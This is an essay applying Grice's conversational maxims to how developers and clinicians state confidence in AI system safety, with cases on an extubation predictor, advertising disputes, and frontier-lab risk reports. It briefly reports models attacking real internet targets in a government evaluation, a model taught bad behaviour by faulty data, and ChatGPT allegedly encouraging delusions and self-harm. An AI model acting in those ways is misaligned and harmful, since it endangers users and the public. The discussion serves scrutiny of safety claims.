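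Grice did not think the maxims equally important. He considered long-windedness a smaller fault than saying something one believes to be false, and he wondered whether truthfulness belonged in the list at all, since the other maxims seem to matter only once a speaker is being truthful. He also doubted that the rule against giving too much information was necessary, because the maxim of relevance might already cover it, though he found relevance very hard to define.

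Speakers can fall short of a maxim quietly or openly, and the difference matters for safety. A developer who quietly leaves out a bad test result is likely to mislead. If the developer instead tells the regulator "we can't discuss that test, for security reasons," they have opted out, in Grice's term, and the regulator at least knows there is something to ask about.

### Implicature

Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". The answer doesn't mention milk, but the listener assumes it is relevant and concludes that the milk has run out and more is on the way. Grice calls this kind of conclusion an implicature. The speaker conveys it without stating it, and the listener can work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

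Leaving something out can also produce an implicature. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than this, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

Suppose a developer tells a hospital, "We found no harmful outputs in testing." The hospital's staff might reason as follows. The developer is offering this as a reason to think the system is safe. It is a reason only if the tests could have found harmful outputs, had there been any. The developer must realise that we will assume they could, and has not corrected us. So the tests must have been good enough to find them.

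The developer doesn't assert any of that. The sentence would still be true if the testers had tried only twenty harmless questions. Grice points out that a speaker can say something true while implicating something false. The developer can cancel the implicature by adding "but we tried only twenty prompts, and none of them was about medicine."

Several explanations may also fit the same remark, so it is often unclear what the speaker has implied. When a developer reports "no harmful outputs", people at the hospital may draw conclusions the developer did not intend. One may conclude that the testers tried hard to provoke the system, and another that the test cases resembled the hospital's patients. A third may conclude that harmful outputs almost never occur, although a clean record supports only an upper limit on how often they occur.

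Whoever checks a safety document has to ask what a reasonable reader will conclude from it, as well as whether each sentence is true. Readers differ in what they infer from omissions. An employer knows that a lukewarm reference suggests doubts about the candidate, but a patient whose leaflet has praise for a system's speed and nothing about its errors may conclude that it makes none.

### Three conversations about one system

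Kaas and Habli propose that a speaker can use the maxims to decide what to say about a system's safety, and an outsider can use them to grade the exchange afterwards. The outsider first checks relevance, which depends on the listener's background as well as the question, then whether quantity and quality are suitably balanced, and then manner. Kaas and Habli illustrate this with three short dialogues about the extubation system.

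Comparing the dialogues with a real system makes them easier to judge. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of the kind mentioned earlier, built on the same hospital records. The network takes in 25 features of a patient every hour. Habli is one of the researchers, and the imaginary developer's answers closely resemble the paper's findings.

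In the dialogue between clinician and developer, the clinician asks which features the system uses. The developer replies that it mainly uses ones that fit clinical expectations, such as how sedated the patient is and the mode of ventilation. Kaas and Habli consider this answer relevant and sufficient. They note that the developer could add that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity, or that the named features are important on average across the whole training dataset, but not necessarily in any particular decision. They worry that either addition might make the answer less relevant.

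The developer tells the clinician that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. This remark should be questioned for its truth and clarity rather than its relevance. In the regulator's dialogue, the developer accepts that all three are inputs, as they are in the real network. If both conversations concern the same system, the remark is false and breaks the maxim of quality. The developer may have meant that the system does not give these inputs much weight, but then the remark is ambiguous and breaks the maxim of manner.

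The point about averages matters to clinicians because they treat one patient at a time. Jia and colleagues produce a separate chart of important features for each patient, to help clinicians decide how far to trust the prediction for that patient. In their example, the patient's spontaneous breathing rate did not contribute to the prediction, but they warn that it might in other cases. A clinician who knew only the general list could easily assume that every prediction depended on the same features.

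The regulator asks why ethnicity, gender and age are inputs, and whether they will bias the predictions. The developer explains that they were in the training data and the team simply left them in. An analysis gave them an importance near zero, so they probably have a negligible effect. Kaas and Habli approve of this answer. It is relevant, but whether it meets the maxim of quality depends on how good the analysis was.

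Jia and colleagues concluded from similar scores that their network does not rely on these features. Their method rescales each input to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a measure of how strongly the output responds to it. An input of zero therefore always scores zero, as happened with the breathing rate. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, gender will score zero for every patient coded 0, however the network uses it. A low average could also hide a large effect on a few patients. These problems don't show that the network is biased, but the developer could have answered the regulator's question about bias more directly by comparing error rates between groups.

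The regulator then asks whether there is any evidence that a system without these inputs performs differently. The developer admits that the team has not trained one, and adds that there is reason to believe removing the inputs would not reduce the risk of bias. Kaas and Habli rightly praise the honesty of this reply, because the developer volunteered a gap in the evidence. They think explaining the reason might be too much information at this stage, because the regulator can always ask. But the developer could have explained briefly that other features can stand in for the missing ones. A regulator who didn't know this might order the developer to remove the three inputs and consider the problem solved.

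### "How can you be sure?"

In the remaining dialogue, a patient or a relative asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will correctly predict when the patient is ready. The clinician replies that such procedures always carry risks, that the machine only assists, and that its predictions are consistent with the clinician's own judgment. The reply ends, "I am confident it will correctly predict when you will be ready." Kaas and Habli judge that this answer satisfies every maxim if the patient has no medical or technical background. They add that a patient who is a doctor or a software engineer might want a more technical answer.

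The answer contains less evidence than it appears to. The patient asked about the system, but the remark about risk is about the procedure. The fact that the system only assists is reassuring if the clinician decides independently, but it doesn't affect how often the system is wrong.

The claim about consistency comes closest to being evidence. But a system can agree with a clinician and still be wrong, since extubation sometimes fails even in patients who meet every criterion. A system that always agreed would share the clinician's mistakes, so a useful one must sometimes disagree. Kaas and Habli know this, since their paper opens with a tired doctor who suspects an impending heart attack that the hospital's diagnostic system does not predict.

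That leaves the statement of confidence. Jia and colleagues' network was right 86% of the time. Its precision for predicting readiness was reported as 82%, so about 18 in every 100 "ready" predictions were wrong. These figures leave out some of the most important patients. The researchers began with 8,860 admissions to one Boston hospital and removed most of them, usually because the records were incomplete. They also removed 249 patients whose extubation had failed, about 9% of the adults who had complete records and left hospital alive. They had a good reason to do so, because those patients may have come off the ventilator too early and the network should not learn from bad timing. But as a result, the test included nobody who had needed the tube back within 48 hours, and needing it back is presumably what the patient is afraid of.

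The maxim of quality requires speakers to have adequate evidence, not to recite it, and Kaas and Habli don't specify what the clinician knows. The clinician may have watched the system do well on the ward for months. That would justify saying that the system is usually right, but not predicting that it will be right about this patient. Given the evidence published for the real network, the prediction breaks the maxim.

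A doctor who tells a patient "I am confident" can't defend the statement by arguing that it accurately describes a state of mind. A patient who has just asked for reasons will assume that the doctor's confidence rests on some. If it doesn't, the doctor has implied something false, even though the statement itself is true.

Even with excellent evidence, the clinician would have broken the maxim of quantity, because "How can you be sure?" asks for the evidence and the answer gives hardly any. Kaas and Habli therefore should not have accepted it. The patient's lack of training doesn't excuse the answer, because a better one needs no technical language. The clinician could have said: "I can't be sure. When researchers tested a system like this on past patients, it was right about 86% of the time, but they left out people who had needed the tube back. I use it as a prompt to check on you, and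 then I decide for myself."

### Persuasion and warranted belief

Kaas and Habli may have been lenient because they think the purpose of such conversations is to persuade. They write that the best exchanges from the listener's point of view are "maximally efficient in persuading them" that the system is safe. They assume throughout that the claim is true and that the speaker is justified in believing it, but the listener wants to find out whether it is true.

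The patient's conversation could take place, word for word, in two hospitals, with the system safe in only one of them. In the other, the patients differ from those in the training records, and nobody has noticed. Both clinicians sound equally confident, and both patients are equally persuaded. By Kaas and Habli's definition, the conversation in the safe hospital may be excellent, but the definition doesn't apply to the other conversation. Nobody in either room can tell which conversation they are having, so a standard like this can't help a listener decide whether to believe the speaker.

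The best reply is that Kaas and Habli ask only how to pass on knowledge that the safety case has already established, much as a teacher explains a theorem without reopening the question of whether it is true. They don't permit manipulation either. The maxim of quality rules out falsehoods and unsupported statements, and the listener is meant to end up with a justified belief, which takes reasons. They also want these conversations to continue for as long as people design, develop and use the system, so that a regulator can keep asking questions.

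This answers the objection that they would let speakers win people over by any means, but it does not justify the assumption of truth. A student can check the proof of a theorem, but a patient asks a clinician because the patient has no way to check the answer. If knowledge of safety is fallible, as Kaas and Habli argue in the same paper, some claims with good safety cases will turn out to be false. A standard for communicating fallible knowledge should cover those claims too. The maxim of quality does not provide enough protection, because a speaker can persuade someone with carefully selected true statements.

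The purpose of the conversation also determines what the maxims require. Kaas and Habli quote Grice's remark that he had stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were a "maximally effective exchange of information", and they think this fits discussions of safety. They don't quote his next point, that this purpose is too narrow because people also talk to influence what others do. Turner complains that readers have long overlooked this caveat. Kaas and Habli treat informing and persuading as the same purpose, but the two set different standards for how much information is enough. A speaker who wants to persuade has said enough once the listener agrees, while one who wants to inform has to go on until the listener knows whatever bears on the decision. Grice's principle also refers to an accepted purpose, and a patient who asks "How can you be sure?" has not accepted persuasion as the purpose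 of the conversation.

A better aim is warranted belief, which means the listener ends up as confident in the safety claim as the evidence justifies, and aware of any doubt that could change their decision. A conversation that ends with the regulator refusing permission could therefore be a very good one. If the developer knows of a defeater, the regulator needs to hear about it, even though it will make the system harder to approve. An outsider could apply this standard without knowing whether the system is safe, by comparing what the listener came away believing with the evidence available. One quick check is whether the speaker would have answered differently if the evidence had been worse. The clinician's original answer fails this check because it would have suited a system that was right 60% of the time equally well.

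*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) similarly lists "Inform, not persuade" as its first rule. In its summary of this approach as applied to COVID-19, The Communication Initiative describes the aim as helping people understand what is known and decide for themselves, rather than leading them to a particular decision.

But patients often want advice, and a clinician who recited the evidence without recommending anything would let them down. A clinician who aims for warranted belief can still make a recommendation, provided that the patient can tell it apart from the evidence and knows how strong the evidence is. A harder problem is that people may disagree about how much confidence a set of results justifies, for the reasons Rudner gave. The speaker can at least state the standard of proof they used, so that the listener can apply a stricter one.

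The maxims also presuppose some cooperation. Robert Harnish, whom Turner quotes, lists kinds of talk where everybody knows they are not in force, including diplomatic encounters, most political speeches and police interrogations of reluctant suspects. A regulator questioning a company after an accident may be in a similar position to the police. Even before an accident, the speaker may have a commercial interest in the answer, so the listener has less reason to rely on implicatures and more reason to ask outright. But cooperation does not require identical interests. Grice observes that two people can work together to mend a car even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. A developer who wants approval and a regulator who is indifferent to the company's profits can still work together to find out how often the system fails.

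### When the maxims conflict

Even a cooperative speaker can't always satisfy every maxim. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one would like to visit a friend if the detour isn't too long. That person asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague for planning a route, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and could only have named one without evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that conflicts between maxims are common, and gives this clash between quantity and quality as an example.

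A hospital in Tokyo might ask how often an extubation system will fail there, when the developer has tested it only in London. The developer has no evidence for any figure precise enough to be useful. "Performance may vary" is true, but the hospital can't tell whether the developer doesn't know the failure rate or is withholding it. Because that vagueness could do harm in a hospital, it is better for the developer to say, "We have no results from Japan."

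Kaas and Habli write of balancing quality against quantity. Their examples suggest they mean choosing how much supporting detail to include, but taken literally, the phrase would allow a speaker to give up some truth for a shorter answer. It is safer to follow Grice, who thought the other maxims matter only once a speaker is being truthful. His view also counts against putting relevance first, since a relevant falsehood can lead to a bad decision, which is worse than wasting the listener's time with an irrelevant truth.

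Telling the full truth conflicts with being brief, even when nobody says anything false. A slide has room for "86% accurate" but not for an account of how the researchers chose their patients. In Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, researchers at the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication describe the constant temptation to cut out uncertainty for the sake of "clarity". If the goal is warranted belief, a detail can be cut only if it wouldn't change the listener's confidence or decision. Jia and colleagues left out 137 patients who had spent less than eight hours on a ventilator, probably after routine surgery. A clinician who treats only long-stay patients can do without that detail, but the 249 failed extubations have to stay in, which takes one more sentence.

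Adding detail can also make listeners doubt a claim. Grice considers a speaker who, when asked whether something is true, volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. The listener may begin to wonder whether the matter is controversial. A developer who answers a simple question with ten minutes of favourable test results runs the same risk, and can reduce it by including unfavourable results.

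Brevity can also conflict with the rule against ambiguity. In Jia and colleagues' design, a prediction of readiness prompts clinicians to start testing the patient's breathing. A relative who hears "ready for extubation" will probably expect the tube to come out within the hour. "Ready for a breathing test" is two words longer, but the relative won't think something has gone wrong if the tube is still there in the evening.

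## Quality: overstating and understating confidence

A developer who claims more confidence in a system than the tests support breaks Grice's maxim of quality, which requires speakers to have adequate evidence for what they say. A developer who claims too little confidence can also break it. For example, "We have no idea whether this works" is false if 3,000 well-chosen tests have found no failures.

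### Judging a claim by its evidence

People overstate confidence in a system's safety when they express more confidence than the evidence available at the time supports, and understate it when they express less. Later events do not change whether a claim was overstated or understated, though people tend to judge claims by how things turned out.

Suppose two developers each claim, with 95% confidence, that their system fails in no more than 0.1% of cases. The first has run 3,000 representative tests without a failure, but the true rate turns out to be 0.15%. That developer was unlucky but did not overstate its confidence. The second has run only twenty tests, so it overstated its confidence even though its system turns out to be almost flawless. A hospital that blamed the first developer and praised the second would be rewarding luck and would be no better at choosing whom to believe next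 time.

Reviewers can apply this standard to a claim they think is true. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Someone relying only on the report therefore had less reason for confidence than its conclusion implied.

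American consumer law uses much the same test. A Federal Register notice (2025) describes the charge that the software company Workado advertised an accuracy figure that was untrue or misleading, or that lacked supporting evidence when the company published it. A company can't answer the last part of that charge with evidence it finds later.

Available evidence has to include evidence that the speaker could easily have obtained. Otherwise, a company could avoid overstating anything by never looking for evidence. How much looking is enough depends on how much effort the check takes and what could go wrong without it. A developer who could compare a system's error rates at two hospitals in an afternoon should do so before telling a third hospital what to expect, but wouldn't need to run a three-year trial first. People will disagree about cases between these two, partly because deciding how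 much evidence is enough requires a value judgment, a problem known as inductive risk.

### Lying, carelessness and honest error

Suppose three developers of extubation systems each tell a hospital that 2% of their system's "ready" predictions are wrong. The first has seen internal results showing 6% and is lying. The second believes the figure, but found it in an old presentation and carelessly never asked which patients it came from. The third ran a sound test, reported the result with its margin of error, and learned a year later that the true rate was 4%. The third developer made an honest error, which is not an overstatement by the definition above.

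Patients can't tell these developers apart, and a wrong prediction hurts them equally in each case. The difference matters for preventing the next one. Penalties may deter liars, but a careless company mostly needs someone whose job is to trace each published figure back to its source. An honest error calls for monitoring and a quick correction. Punishing it like a lie would lead developers to test less or make vaguer claims.

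A company can overstate its confidence even when nobody lies. The engineer who ran the test knows that it covered only one hospital, but the marketing team wants a number for a brochure, and nobody tells them about the limitation. An honest error can also become dishonest. If a developer publishes a figure of 2% on its website, learns that the correct figure is 4%, and leaves the page unchanged, it is in effect repeating a claim every day that it knows is wrong.

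### What each error costs

A simple example shows how both errors do harm. Say that a hospital gains 1 unit of value each time it uses a system and the system is right, and loses 30 units each time the system fails. Not using it is worth zero. If the failure rate is p, the average value of using the system is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 30 = 1 − 31p

This is positive only when p is below 1/31, or about 3.2%. A hospital that knows the true rate will use the system only if the rate is below that threshold.

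Now suppose the developer says 1% and the truth is 5%. The hospital goes ahead, and over 1,000 cases it gains 950 units from 950 successes and loses 1,500 from 50 failures. That is a net loss of 550 units, or 0.55 per case on average. If the developer instead says 10% and the truth is 1%, the hospital declines and forgoes 0.69 per case, or 690 units over 1,000 cases, so understating confidence does more damage in this example than overstating it.

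The size of a misstatement is a poor guide to the harm it does. A hospital told 10% when the truth is 5% was right to decline anyway, so the mistake costs it nothing. A hospital told 3% when the truth is 4% loses 0.24 per case, because one percentage point carried it across the threshold. (Real hospitals would also use the figure to decide how closely to watch the system, so even a mistake that leaves the main decision unchanged may do some harm.)

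Overstating and understating confidence harm different people. When a developer overstates, the extra failures harm patients first, then the clinicians and the hospital who have to answer for them. The developer has already been paid, and bears none of these losses unless a contract or a court makes it cover some. When a developer understates, it loses a sale and patients miss the system's benefits, such as a day less on the ventilator. Those patients never find out. Hospitals investigate when a tube comes out too early, but nobody files an incident report about a pneumonia that a better-described system might have prevented.

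Developers have reasons to overstate and understate their confidence in a system at the same time. Confident claims help sell the system, while broad warnings help defend against lawsuits. A developer can therefore advertise 98% accuracy in a brochure and disclaim any guarantee of accuracy in the terms of use, leaving a customer who reads both with little idea of how accurate the system is.

### Accuracy figures under investigation

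Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a generative model produces. The software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

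Under the rule of three from the surgical literature, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain one. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. This does not prove that Pieces lacked the evidence for its figure, but a hospital could have done this calculation and asked how the company had checked and what counted as "severe".

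Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the 2024 settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that the company paid no money. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court has ruled on the dispute, so the case is better evidence of what regulators will challenge than of how often the software was wrong.

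Workado claimed that its software could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy. If half of those texts came from AI, random guessing would have scored about 50%. The FTC said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Even if the 98% figure had been right for academic prose, the claim would have overstated the software's accuracy for a blogger or teacher who bought it to check other kinds of writing. The FTC's 2025 final order bars Workado from claiming that such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and requires it to email its customers about the settlement.

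In its case against Evolv Technologies, which makes security scanners that use AI, the FTC alleged that the company advertised them as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, Evolv had installed the scanners in more than 800 American schools. No amount of testing could have supported a promise to detect "all weapons", and a single miss was enough to refute it. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student.

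The settlement the FTC proposed in November 2024 required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector* reports that the company was pleased the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. That may be a fair description of the case, since a scanner can be well worth having and still perform much worse than advertised. But a school that believes the advertisements may stop using guards.

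Researchers can expose an overstatement in medicine without a regulator. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic reported the model's performance as between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert level they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

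Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. If so, the published score applied only to a tuned model, and hospitals needed to know that when they saw the score. It would be hard to show that anyone lied, because the company reported what it had measured, and the result did not hold for another hospital's patients. The original claim was at worst careless, and the evaluation gap should lead every developer to expect this kind of carelessness.

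### A verdict revised after six months

Unusually, Anthropic published both a risk rating that it later revised and the facts that undermined it. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged that its models added a "very low but not negligible" risk of someone making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The judgment rested largely on classifiers, programs that check what a model is writing and block dangerous answers. The report listed the people these classifiers did not restrict: up to 10,000 staff at one life-sciences company, government users with security clearance, and "a few hundred" others.

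*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people hired by outside vendors had about 133 million exchanges with the models on those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic then changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

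As far as anyone knows, nothing bad happened. Anthropic had another model read every message people sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest came from people whose job was to provoke dangerous answers. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report.

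The February verdict was acceptable judged by its outcome, but too confident given the evidence. There is no sign that Anthropic knew in February about the gap, which had then been open for nine months. The usual records would not have revealed it, because the setting had also disabled the logging. But the February report described regular checks in which the company sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. Sending a few of those prompts through the vendors' platforms would very probably have exposed the problem. Because the whole verdict depended on this safeguard, skipping that check looks more like carelessness than bad luck.

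In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might go down for a time but said it expected this to be rare. This expectation about its own operations had less support than its claims about whether outsiders could trick the classifiers, which it had put a great deal of effort into testing. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying thing about the gap is that there are likely to be others like it.

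### Safety claims in court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as OpenAI's unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. Their evidence that the company presented its product as safe includes a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. It also includes the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, which are the only safety claims many parents will see.

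Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, treats Arizona's charges against OpenAI as a good guide to the suits that rely entirely on consumer protection law. Some states, such as Arkansas, add other claims, including negligence. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight, and that it deceived people by omission, for example about design features that foster dependence on the chatbot. Only these charges depend on what the company told people and what it knew at the time. Other counts, such as inadequate testing, concern the design itself. Zweifel-Keegan considers the evidence so far, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, to be limited.

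OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding to them, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The remark about perfection is true but does not answer the charge, because the states need only show that OpenAI promised more than it had reason to. The protections are more relevant. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) observes that every allegation may date from before then. If so, the new version could reduce future harm, but it would not show that earlier claims had adequate support. The states' claims remain allegations. California filed its own suit in November, which also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California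 AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

Accusers can misstate confidence too. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and readers can reasonably ask for evidence of that, as they can for a claim that ChatGPT is safe.

General consumer law applies to AI companies as it does to other companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, adds specific duties for companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of these duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. All covered developers must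 report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the act protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception closely fits the distinctions drawn above. A lie is not in good faith, and a careless statement may be in good faith but is not reasonable, so neither is exempt. An honest error meets both conditions. The prohibition isn't limited to statements that understate a risk, so as worded, a developer could also break it by exaggerating one.

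The act is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. This definition excludes bad medical advice that harms people one at a time, however many people it harms. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

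### Warnings that fit every system

No developer is widely known to have been sued for understating an AI system's safety. Such understatement could still be common, because the people it harms seldom know that it has harmed them.

The most common form of understating confidence is probably the blanket disclaimer, such as "This system may make mistakes. Check important information." This is true of both the best and the worst systems, so if developers attach it to both, it should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. "We cannot rule out serious harm" has the same weakness when developers use it as a default, because testing alone can never rule out a failure in any system.

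In the example with a threshold of 3.2%, suppose there are ten systems, five of which fail in 1% of cases and five in 5%, and all ten carry the same warning. If a hospital heeds the warning and uses none of them, it gains nothing. If it learns to ignore the warning and uses all ten equally, it gains 0.07 per case on average, because the bad systems cancel out most of the benefit of the good ones. If each developer had stated the true rate, the hospital would have used only the five good systems and gained an average of about 0.35 across all the cases, more than it gains by either heeding or ignoring the blanket warning.

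People learn to ignore warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers on the alerts that hospital software shows doctors when they prescribe drugs, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Overriding a pointless alert is good practice, but the habit can extend to alerts that matter. Clinicians in Michigan could have formed this habit with Epic's sepsis model, which gave about seven false alerts for each correct one.

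After a stabbing, school officials raised the sensitivity of their Evolv scanners. According to the FTC, this led to a "50% false alarm rate", which could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the harmless pupils set one off. Evolv later introduced a more sensitive setting and told customers that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. This warning was much more useful than "no system is perfect" because a head teacher could use it to plan the morning's screening.

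"Cannot rule out" can also be useful if it comes with reasons and leads to action, but it would be a formality if a company said it about every product and did nothing as a result. In its February report, Anthropic says that its more capable models "potentially" cross its threshold for significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons, and that it is highly uncertain about this. It therefore keeps those models under stronger protections.

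Expressing doubt can also be a way to avoid responsibility. If a manufacturer tells clinicians to verify every prediction, it shifts the blame for errors onto them, which is fair only if they can verify the predictions. A doctor can check whether a patient is coughing strongly, but not whether the training data suited the hospital. An honest manufacturer would tell the doctor which predictions most need checking.

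Mowshowitz finds something similar in the phrase "an abundance of caution". Anthropic used it in August to explain restarting part of a model's training after a faulty dataset taught the model to behave badly. Mowshowitz approved of the restart but would have preferred the company to treat it as obvious. To him, the phrase suggests that the speaker thinks a precaution may be unnecessary and is taking it to escape blame if something goes wrong. A listener who hears it that way will conclude that the danger was slight.

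Expressing doubt can make a system look safer than it is. For decades, tobacco companies described the link between smoking and cancer as unproven, which made cigarettes seem safer than the evidence indicated. Similarly, a developer who answers each report of harm with "we can't be sure that our system caused it" may be understating the evidence of danger and therefore overstating the system's safety.

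### Is caution always the safer error?

Many engineers would say that a developer who is unsure should err towards pessimism, and there are good arguments for this. In the example, an overstatement can cause a loss of up to 30 units in a single case, while an understatement can never cause a loss of more than 1. A hospital that turns down a good system can reverse its decision the next year, but a patient's death is irreversible. And since sellers have a commercial reason to overstate, a rule that favours understatement might make their claims more accurate.

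The argument from unequal stakes double-counts the stakes. The hospital's threshold is only 3.2% because a failure does 30 times as much harm as a success does good. Suppose the developer measures a failure rate of 2% but reports 6% to be safe, without telling anyone about the added margin. The hospital applies its threshold, which already allows for how bad failures are, and declines a system worth 0.38 per case.

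The developer is also poorly placed to decide how much to overstate the failure rate, because listeners have different amounts to lose. If a listener gains 1 unit from a success and loses C units from a failure, using the system is worthwhile only when the failure rate is below 1/(1 + C). That threshold is 10% for a listener who would lose 9 units and 1% for one who would lose 99. A failure rate inflated to protect the second listener will mislead the first.

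Being able to change a decision later is useful only if somebody collects the evidence that would justify the change, and a system that everyone has turned down produces no record of use. A hospital could gather evidence at very little risk by running the system alongside its doctors without showing them the predictions. The hospital is much more likely to try this if the developer describes the system as "untested in hospitals like yours" rather than "unsafe".

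Padding failure rates fails to correct for sellers' optimism because listeners adjust. Once hospitals know that developers report triple their true failure rates, they will divide every figure by three. If a developer then reports an accurate 6%, the hospital will read it as 2%, overestimate the system's safety, and lose 0.86 per case by using it. Independent checks of the figures would correct for the seller's interest without this side effect.

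The case for understating confidence is strongest when the possible harm is enormous and permanent, as with biological weapons, but an accurate statement is usually enough to justify refusing to use a system in such cases. If a failure would do a million times as much harm as a success does good, using the system is worthwhile only if its failure rate is below about one in a million. A developer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure need only report that result and explain that it supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Anyone who accepts those stakes will then decline to use the system.

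Anthropic's other change of rating in August is harder to classify. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", while stating that its arguments probably still supported "very low". By its own account, then, it claimed less confidence in safety than its arguments justified. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the main reason for the change as a British government evaluation in which models, with their normal safeguards removed, attacked real targets on the internet in ten of 122 runs. Mowshowitz thinks the new rating is, if anything, too confident. Because the arguments themselves could be wrong, he thinks the evidence supports a rating of at least "low", and he is inclined to call the risk "medium".

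He has a good point, because doubt about whether an argument is sound is indirect uncertainty and belongs in the estimate. On that view, "low" was not a precaution. Either way, Anthropic helped readers by publishing both the rating and its view of what the arguments supported, so that anyone who disagreed with the adjustment could undo it.

Developers can do the same with ordinary test results. The developer who found four errors in 300 "ready" predictions can report a failure rate of 1.3% and add that the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. A hospital that accepts a failure rate of up to 3.2% can then go ahead, while one that accepts only 1% will decline. If the developer rounds the figure up to 5% to be safe, both will decline, and the first won't know it had good reason to go ahead.

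## Quantity: how much to disclose

Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. People who ask whether an AI system is safe usually have something to decide, so a workable definition of "enough" is that nothing left out would change their decision. By this definition, a critic who says a safety report discloses too little has to name a missing fact and a reader whose decision it would have changed.

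### What the hospital needs to know

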